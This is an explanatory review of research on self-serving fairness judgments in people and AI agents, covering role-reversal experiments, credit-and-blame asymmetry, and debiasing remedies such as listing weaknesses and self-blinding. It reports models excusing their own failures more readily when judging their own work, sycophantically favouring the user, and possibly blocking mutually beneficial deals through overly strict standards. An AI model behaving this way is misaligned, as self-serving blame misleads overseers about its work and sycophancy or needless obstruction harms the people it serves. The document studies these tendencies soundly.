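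GPT-4o gave the second person 20 when it was that person and 60 when it was the third, so its role gap for the second person's payoff was 20 − 60 = −40. As an outsider it also gave the second person 60, so the whole gap arose because it gave itself 40 points less when it was the second person. Gemini's gap was 40 − 20 = 20, and all of it came from its answer as the third person, when it took 97 for itself instead of 52. Llama's gap was zero. It took 97 as the third person, which might look selfish to a researcher who tested only that role, but it gave the third person about the same payoff in every role.

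Claude's gap was also zero, although its answer changed when it had a stake. It gave the second person 60 as an outsider but 40 as either beneficiary. It gave up 20 points as the second person and took nothing extra as the third. The researchers could detect this change only because they also had the outsider's answer.

The other case had mixed results too. Claude lowered the third person's payoff from 43 to 23 when it took that person's role, while GPT-4o raised it from 43 to 52. Across both cases, there were 16 comparisons between what a model gave a beneficiary as an outsider and what it gave itself as that beneficiary. The models gave themselves more in three, less in four, and about the same in nine.

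These are only the most common answers, and some were not very common. For example, GPT-4o gave itself 20 in 35% of its answers. Averages can also change when the most common answer doesn't. Llama gave the third person 97 in 69% of its answers as an outsider, and chose almost the same division in 98% of its answers as the third person. Hosseini and Khanna report that every model had at least one case in which a person's payoff rose overall when the model took that person's place.

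The researchers write in their introduction that being a participant affected all the models. The models' answers did change, but that doesn't mean they all favoured themselves. In the case shown in the table, the researchers also listed the people and items in a different order when the model had a stake. Since reordering alone sometimes changed the most common answer of every model except GPT-4o, the different order might explain some of the apparent role effects.

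People had answered the same case in an earlier questionnaire. As outsiders, 28% of them chose the division that gave the second person about 60, compared with 34% when they were that person, a difference that was not statistically significant. A questionnaire about imaginary items gives people little reason to favour themselves, so this task may be poor at detecting the bias, and the result doesn't conflict with the role gaps found in other experiments.

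### Stricter judgments about one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* includes newer models and a more closely matched comparison with people. Each of 150 people judged ten cases in which they were one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. Each item was worth between $1 and $50 to the participant's pirate. Seven models then answered the same questions in the same order, giving about 1,500 answers per model. Some questions asked whether the pirate's share was acceptable. Others asked whether the pirate wanted to keep it or swap with someone else, and a decision to keep it counted as a sign that it was fair.

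The models' answers matched those of the corresponding people in only 55% to 67% of cases. The newest model, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched them in 61%. It also accepted far fewer shares than people did in a comparison using shares that met a one-quarter standard or a looser version of it. When participants could see only their own items, people accepted 80% of these shares and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33%. When participants could see everyone's items, the figures were 86% and 19%.

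The models behaved more selfishly than people in some respects. A substantial fraction of people agreed to swaps that left their own pirate worse off but helped another, while most models never did. Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also more likely than people to choose swaps that benefited only themselves. However, when a swap that helped both pirates was available, all the models accepted it more than 80% of the time, compared with less than half the time for people.

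None of this measures self-serving fairness judgments as defined here, because no model judged the same share as an outsider. GPT-5.6-Terra might have rejected a poor share whoever was going to receive it. In that case it was applying a strict standard, even if that suited the pirate whose place it took. The researchers could settle this by asking a fresh copy of the model whether another pirate should find the same share acceptable, and checking whether the acceptance rate rises above 19%.

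Another problem with the swap questions is that someone may want a better bundle without thinking their own is unfair. The models' written reasoning suggests that the question changed what they considered. When three of the models saw only their own items and judged whether their share was acceptable, they mostly wrote about whether they had received at least a quarter of the total value. When they considered a swap, they mostly wrote about their own payoff, unless nobody could gain by swapping. A role gap based on swaps could therefore be much larger than one based on direct fairness judgments.

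*Fair Like Us?* warns that a strict model could block agreements that would benefit everyone. This is plausible when the items can't be split. If two heirs both want their mother's only ring, any division without compensation will leave one envious, and an agent that insists on an envy-free result will reject it. But the models in the study judged completed divisions and chose swaps, so the warning about negotiations is an inference.

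### Credit and blame

Judgments of responsibility can affect judgments of fairness, since someone who claims more of the credit can also claim a larger proportional share. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, ran the cleanest role reversal among these studies. They created 200 records of failed tasks with ambiguous causes, such as a program that ran out of time because of either its code or a slow server. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had done the task and once as an outside reviewer, and had to blame either the agent or outside causes. The researchers changed only the instructions about the model's role.

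Half the records involved two AI agents working together. The table shows how the role changed the verdict on those 100 records.

| Model | Blamed outside causes only when it was the agent | Blamed outside causes only when it was the reviewer | Net shift in the agent's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 | 5 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 8 | 23 |
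| QwQ-32B | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 3 | 26 |

The net shift is a better estimate of bias than the total number of changed verdicts, because an unstable model would change some answers in both directions even without a bias. GPT-5 changed its verdict on 33 records, but 10 of those changes went against the agent's interests. GPT-5.1 blamed outside causes for 55 failures when it was the agent and 35 when it was the reviewer, a net shift of 20.

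The effect depended on the task. In the other 100 records, an agent had worked for a human user, and GPT-5.1's net shift was only 4. The model blamed the agent for 94 of those failures whichever role it was given, so the role had little room to matter. A case can fail to reveal a bias if the model finds the answer obvious.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, in a food-finding game and compared them with 764 people who had played it. Each player chose one of nine locations to look for food, where locations with more food also had a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result equally. Each player then rated their own responsibility from 0 to 1, as credit if the pair found food and as blame if the predator caught them.

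On average, people claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures. The agents' difference was 0.031, less than half as large but still reliably above zero. The agents' result comes from one model, and the researchers had given the agents different attitudes to risk. These differences also don't measure how either partner would have divided the food. Someone could take too much credit for a success and still consider an equal split fair.

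People with a larger credit-and-blame difference tended to give less weight to their partner's outcomes. This relationship was weaker among the agents, and it disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. Agents still moved towards their partners' preferred locations, but without the back-and-forth adjustment that people made. The way an agent assigned responsibility was therefore a poor guide to how willing it would be to compromise.

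### From a role gap to a failed deal

None of these studies shows that self-serving fairness judgments make AI agents fail to agree. The models in Hosseini and Khanna's study and in *Fair Like Us?* had nobody to negotiate with. Li and colleagues measured blame for failures that had already happened. Okada and colleagues paired their agents, but the midpoint rule settled every disagreement automatically, so an impasse was impossible.

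No published experiment appears to have recorded private fairness judgments from both roles and then tested whether agents reach fewer deals when those judgments are further apart. Being a beneficiary changed what four models from 2024 called fair, though not always in their own favour. Several newer models excused failures more readily when judging their own work, and GPT-5.6-Terra was stricter than people about its own share. These are different tendencies in different tasks, and newer models may not share them.

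A role gap might have no effect on bargaining. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examines a "judgment-action gap" between what a model judges right as an observer and what it does as the agent in a matching situation. Similarly, an agent for Ruth might call $66 fair in private and then accept $50 without objection. Cosentino and colleagues found that agreements followed opening offers, which is another reason to expect only a weak connection between the role gap and bargaining.

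In people, stubbornness can explain both a large gap between the two sides' fairness judgments and their failure to reach a deal. This is less of a problem with copies of one model, because they start with the same disposition. If two copies receive the same prompt and one gives $70 as the fair amount while the other gives $58, the difference comes from random variation in the output.

After collecting the private judgments, a researcher could use that variation by pairing some copies whose figures match and others whose figures differ by $12 in favour of their own sides. The copies would keep their figures but not the reasoning they wrote, because an argument for $70 might also contain tough language that affects the talks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 11% of the matching pairs fail to agree, compared with 18% of the others. The difference in fairness judgments would then account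 for 7 of the 18 percentage points, and other causes would account for the remaining 11.

That comparison is essential because language models can fail at the mechanics of bargaining. In Davidson and colleagues' benchmark, two copies of GPT-4 accepted the same terms in only 28% of games, and both also used the phrase required to confirm the deal in only 19%. Current models are far more capable, but if an agent fails to confirm an agreement, the result still looks like an impasse, even if both sides had called the same division fair.

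## Reducing the bias, and what to do when disagreement remains

Of the remedies researchers have tried on people, asking negotiators to write down the weaknesses of their own case produced the most striking result. It made their forecasts more realistic, but a later study suggests it may not change what they think is fair. Even a perfect remedy for bias would leave some disputes unsettled, because unbiased people can hold different principles.

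### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

In 1997, Babcock and colleagues tested this remedy on 98 business students, 70 from the University of Chicago and 28 from the University of Pennsylvania, who bargained in pairs over the motorcycle accident. All the students knew their role before reading the file. In 23 of the 49 pairs, both students then read a notice saying that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are surprised by the judge's ruling. They listed the weaknesses in their own case privately, so the other side could not use the list against them. The other 26 pairs made no list.

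| | No list (26 pairs) | List (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average rounds to settle, counting a failure as seven | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's forecast of the award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The smaller gap in forecasts could explain much of the improvement. By the last round, settling can save at most $10,000 in fees, so a gap of $21,783 rules out a deal on money alone, while a gap of $4,676 could still allow one.

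Listing weaknesses may also have made people less sure of their forecasts, and so more willing to compromise even when the forecasts were far apart. Pairs without a list took longer to settle when the gap between their forecasts was larger, but the size of the gap made no apparent difference among pairs with a list. However, there may have been too few slow negotiations in that group for a relationship to show.

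The percentages come from nine pairs that failed to settle in one group and one pair in the other. The forecast gap of $4,676 has a standard error of $6,091, so the true gap could be zero, or it could be more than $15,000. The students were bargaining for points towards their course grade. Babcock and colleagues had found similar results in earlier experiments on the same case with money as the reward, but neither reward is much like having $100,000 at stake.

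The students may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, reprint a longer version of the notice than the 1997 paper does. This version told students that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', and that pairs who differed widely were more likely to end up in court. A cooperative student could have taken this as a hint to give a moderate forecast and settle. The grade incentives worked against that because they rewarded accurate forecasts and good terms.

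### Why warnings fail

The notice probably did not produce the whole effect, because warnings alone have a poor record. In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues told disputants about the bias, but neither its size nor the settlement rate changed. The disputants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

This result is hard to reconcile with Kohnz's model, in which talks break down because a proposer doesn't realise that the responder has a different idea of fairness. The warned disputants expected a difference, so under the model they should have made more acceptable offers. Perhaps they saw no reason to accommodate a view they blamed on bias, in which case a warning can give each side a new argument against the other.

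Asking people to be neutral has not worked any better. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) reports on 391 students at two leading American law schools who argued a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. The students were randomly assigned to be counsel for the government, counsel for the defendant or a judge. Afterwards, over half of the government's counsel predicted that the government would win, compared with under a fifth of the defendant's counsel. The judges were in between. In most semesters, the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less.

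In two semesters, half the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer", but it had no detectable effect. The survey was anonymous and the argument was over, so the students had little reason to feign confidence in their side. They were predicting a ruling rather than judging fairness, but a prediction should be easier to correct because it has a right answer.

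Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to help much either. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which people playing prosecutors and defence lawyers could earn €100 for accurately predicting the court's ruling, but their predictions remained biased.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case differs from all of these because it gives them a specific task. Someone who tries to "be fair" may look inward, find no bias and carry on, but having to name three problems with their own case makes them look at evidence they would otherwise have skipped.

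### Better forecasts, but the same idea of fairness

Babcock and colleagues collected both fairness judgments and forecasts in 1997 but reported only the forecasts. Stark and Milyavsky measured both. They gave an updated version of the accident file to 468 students at 12 American law schools, who acted as lawyers for one side. The claim was now $150,000 and the judge's award was $45,840. About half the students listed the weaknesses in their client's case.

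| Plaintiff's lawyers' average minus defendant's lawyers' average | No list | List |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the judge's award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

The list of weaknesses eliminated the gap in forecasts but barely changed the gap in fairness judgments. The evidence that it affected forecasts is weaker than it looks, because the original forecast gap was small and could have been due to chance. But the contrast between forecasts and fairness judgments was statistically significant. The students seem to have taken the task seriously, and most listed more than one sensible weakness.

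One explanation is that a weakness in the evidence directly affects what a judge will do. If the plaintiff waited two months to see a doctor, a judge may doubt the injury, so his lawyer should expect a smaller award. But the lawyer may still believe that the injury was real and that $60,000 would be fair compensation.

The wording of the question may matter too. The earlier experiments asked what was fair "from the vantage point of a neutral third party", which is close to asking for a forecast. Stark and Milyavsky asked the students what they themselves would consider fair, "irrespective of the judge's award". If the students had been asked the earlier question, a list might have narrowed the gap in their answers.

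The 1997 result has two possible explanations. The list may have changed the students' fairness judgments as well as their forecasts, though the paper doesn't show this. Or the fairness judgments may have stayed far apart, and nearly all the pairs settled anyway. If the second is right, people can settle while still disagreeing about fairness, provided they agree about what will happen if they don't settle. That would count against the claim that fairness judgments were the main cause of impasse here. However, Stark and Milyavsky point out that in the 1993 experiment, gaps in fairness judgments predicted impasse even better than gaps in forecasts did.

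Their study did not record any negotiations, so it can't show which of these readings is right. A repeat of the 1997 experiment could show this if it reported both judgments and the settlements.

It is also doubtful whether the remedy works on practising lawyers. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study in which a similar exercise did not reduce lawyers' overconfidence in their predictions about their own pending cases. The researchers suggested that people with more invested in a case are harder to move. Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, studied 166 participants and likewise found that legal advisers' predictions of an award were biased and that the bias persisted despite attempts to remove it.

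### Other remedies for people

Another approach is to have people judge the case before they know which side they are on. In the original accident experiments, participants who did this showed no self-serving bias and settled more often, though the replication found a much smaller effect on settlement. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult in practice because people in a real dispute, such as a motorcyclist hit by a car, already know which side they are on.

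The method is more useful when people can foresee a dispute. Ruth and Omar could have agreed how to divide the $100 before they started work. If each was equally likely to do 70% of the work, each would have expected $50 on average under either rule, so neither would have had a financial reason to prefer one rule over the other.

Perspective-taking asks people to consider how the dispute looks to the other side. Stark and Milyavsky think it may suit fairness judgments better than listing weaknesses. They cite studies in which it reduced bias in people's views of fair pay, their own contribution to a group project and a fair share of limited resources. In the accident case, the defendant's lawyer might have to think of an innocent reason why the plaintiff waited two months to see a doctor. Stark and Milyavsky did not test this, so we don't know whether it would have closed the $16,000 gap.

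Perspective-taking could also backfire, as the title of a study by Epley and colleagues, *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking*, suggests. A fisher who imagines the season from a rival's point of view may realise how tempting it is for the rival to overfish, and decide to overfish first.

A neutral third party can help as a mediator, who helps the parties reach their own agreement, or as an arbitrator, who decides for them. Babcock and colleagues complain that mediators often just urge people to settle without changing how they see the case, and suggest that courts add the list of weaknesses to mediation. Studies of a court-ordered arbitration programme for car accident claims in New Jersey found that most of the cases it handled would have settled anyway, and that it had no appreciable effect on settlement rates or costs. Some litigants may have stayed in the dispute because they hoped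 for a favourable award.

Nor does serving as a neutral reliably make people impartial later, as Halko and Miettinen found when arbitrators became stakeholders.

### Self-blinding in language models

A language model can consult a copy of itself that doesn't know which party is the user. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, call this self-blinding. In a dispute between a user and someone else, it works as follows:

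1. The model reads both sides' accounts, one labelled as the user's and the other as the opponent's.
2. It rewrites the question with neutral labels, such as "Person D" and "Person Q".
3. It sends the rewritten question to a fresh copy of itself, which has seen nothing else.
4. The copy chooses a side.
5. The original model reads that choice and gives its own answer, which may be different.

To measure the bias, Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes about matters such as dirty dishes, overhanging trees and inheritances. Each prompt gave both accounts in full and asked the model which side it would take. They swapped which account belonged to the user and which came first, and left everything else the same. This is a role reversal, although the model was judging a dispute for the user, not negotiating.

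They measured the model's support for each position in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing that position divided by the probability of choosing the other. The bias towards the user is then

log-odds of siding with a position when the user holds it − log-odds when the opponent holds it.

An unbiased model would score zero. A score of 9.2 could mean that the model sides with a position 99% of the time when the user holds it and 1% of the time when the opponent does.

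| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 9.3 |
| Ignore which party is the user, or answer as if you didn't know | More than 11 | 2.5 to 6.6 |
| Do not be sycophantic | More than 11 | −5.9 |

The instructions to ignore the user's identity reduced the bias without removing it. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the opponent instead. An agent for Ruth that overcorrected like this would concede too much, and she might mistake its concessions for impartiality.

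Christian and Mazor then gave the models their blinded copies' answers. Both models usually followed these answers, and the remaining bias was much smaller than under any instruction, though still statistically significant. GPT-4.1 followed its copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it sided with the opponent. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%.

Because the models overrode an unbiased answer they had just read, Christian and Mazor conclude that they were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but the percentages support a weaker claim. GPT-4.1 overrode its copy in 24% of the cases where the copy had not favoured the user, but also in 17% of the cases where it had, so many of its overrides did not serve the user. Only the difference between these rates suggests favouritism, and it doesn't show whether the model knew it was favouring the user.

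A second experiment shows why the copy must never have seen the information it is meant to exclude. The models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without information about race and gender. When GPT-4.1 had that information, its answers differed from its blinded answers by an average of 3.9 on the log-odds scale. The difference rose to 9.2 when the researchers asked what it would have decided without the information, and to 7.3 when they put a redacted version of the case in the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. When the model had access to a blinded copy's answer, the difference fell below 3.9.

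### From judging disputes to negotiating

In the dispute tests, the researchers had to do the blinding themselves. On their own, Qwen almost never consulted a copy and GPT-4.1 did so in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, but the models' questions often left out information the copy needed. Both models are now far behind the best available, and newer ones may write better questions.

A negotiating agent would face a harder problem, because Christian and Mazor's copies always saw both sides' accounts, but Ruth's agent may have only hers. If the file describes her two lost weekends in detail and mentions Omar's work in one line, replacing "Ruth" with "Person D" won't remove the slant. The agent could also add its own slant when it summarises the case. It would be safer to have a simple program replace the names in the original documents, and to include Omar's account if he will supply one.

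Christian and Mazor tried versions of two human remedies on models. Telling a model to disregard the user's identity failed, as similar reminders to law students had. Self-blinding, which resembles judging without knowing one's role, mostly worked. Christian and Mazor did not have models list the weaknesses of the user's case or take the opponent's perspective. Both would be easy to add to an agent's instructions, but for AI negotiators they remain proposals until a test measures the role gap with and without them. If models respond as the law students did, listing weaknesses would improve an agent's forecast of an arbitrator's award but would not change its idea of a fair share.

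### When only one side corrects its bias

In the 1997 experiment, either both members of a pair made a list or neither did, so it can't show what happens to someone who makes one alone, but a calculation gives some idea. Suppose an unbiased judge would give Ruth $60 and Omar $40, but bias leads Ruth to think her fair share is $70 and Omar to think his is $50. As before, b is how much each of them minds every dollar below what they think is fair. If they can agree, they settle on Nash's solution.

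| Who judges without bias | Ruth and Omar receive if b is 2 | Ruth and Omar receive if b is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $56.67 and $43.33 | $20 each (no deal) |
| Only Ruth | $53.33 and $46.67 | $54 and $46 |
| Only Omar | $60 and $40 | $62 and $38 |
| Both | $60 and $40 | $60 and $40 |

If b is 2, Ruth and Omar would have reached a deal anyway, and correcting her own bias costs Ruth $3.33. If b is 4, they would not have reached a deal, and correcting her bias gains her $34, although she still gets $6 less than if Omar had corrected his too. Correcting only one's own bias therefore benefits a principal when impasse is likely, at the risk of a small loss when it isn't.

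Ruth can reduce the sacrifice by keeping her corrected judgment private. Her agent could open at $70 and use the $60 figure only to decide which offers to accept. But that gives Omar a reason to do the same, and two agents that open high may run out of time before they agree.

### What debiasing leaves behind

Suppose both agents consult blinded copies, and Ruth's gives $70 to the partner who did more of the work, while Omar's gives that partner $50. Neither copy was told whom its answer would benefit, so the remaining $20 gap isn't self-serving. It reflects a difference in principle, or at least in how the two models tend to judge such cases, and further debiasing won't remove it.

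People still disagree when they don't know their own position. Halko and Miettinen describe an experiment by Becker and Miller in which participants divided money before they knew who would start out richer. Some ignored the unequal starting amounts, some compensated for them fully, and others compensated partly. Halko and Miettinen's own arbitrators, who had no stake in the division, varied in similar ways. In Vienna, some pairs who had judged the case before the quiz still failed to agree, although they showed no role gap.

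The remedy depends on which kind of disagreement remains, so it helps to identify that first. If the parties' blinded judgments agree but their demands differ, they are biased or posturing, and showing them the blinded figure may help. If their blinded judgments differ, they need a procedure that both can accept without agreeing on the principle.

### Procedures for the disagreement that remains

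| Procedure | Ruth's share | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between the two rules | $70 or $50 | One partner gets a share that they consider unfair |
| Split the difference between the claims | $60 | It rewards whoever exaggerates more |
| Let an arbitrator decide | Whatever the arbitrator thinks is fair | Arbitrators have fairness ideals too |
| Agree on a rule before roles are known | $70 or $50, depending on the rule | Most people in a dispute already know their role |

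In the simple formula, a coin toss and an even split are worth the same. Ruth gets $60 on average from the coin and $60 for certain from the split, and her average shortfall from $70 is $10 either way. If b is 4, Omar would turn down both, because even $40 falls too far short of the $50 he thinks is fair. A coin can help only if it changes what he counts as fair, so that he accepts $30 after losing an honest toss although he would have rejected it as an offer. Some people do think that way, but others would walk out when they lost, so the partners would have to make the result binding beforehand. The coin's clearest advantage is for things that nobody can split, such as the mother's ring that two heirs both want.

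Splitting the difference works better if the parties start from judgments they can't inflate. Two AI agents could submit the figures from their blinded copies and settle halfway between them. Ruth would then gain nothing by opening at $90. But each side would have to trust that the other had really used a blinded copy. A company could also train its model to hold whichever principle usually favours the company, and blinding would not reveal that.

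An arbitrator can end a dispute that the parties can't, but they may then argue over who should arbitrate. A union will want someone who believes in rewarding seniority, while an employer will want someone who believes in rewarding output. Arbitration can also help the parties settle, because it turns part of the question "What is fair?" into "What will the arbitrator award?" Stark and Milyavsky's results suggest that people can correct their answers to the second question more easily than their answers to the first. Two parties who expect the same award have a reason to settle for about that amount and save the fees, even if one of them thinks it's unjust.

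A rule agreed in advance avoids most of these problems because nobody knows yet whom it will favour. Two firms that expect to trade often could write the same rule into both agents' instructions before either knows which firm will contribute more to a given project. Their managers might still disagree on principle, as Becker and Miller's participants did, but neither would know which rule would earn their firm more. The rule also has to be specific. If it only requires shares to match contributions, the agents can still disagree about how to measure contributions, and by then each will know which measure favours its own firm.
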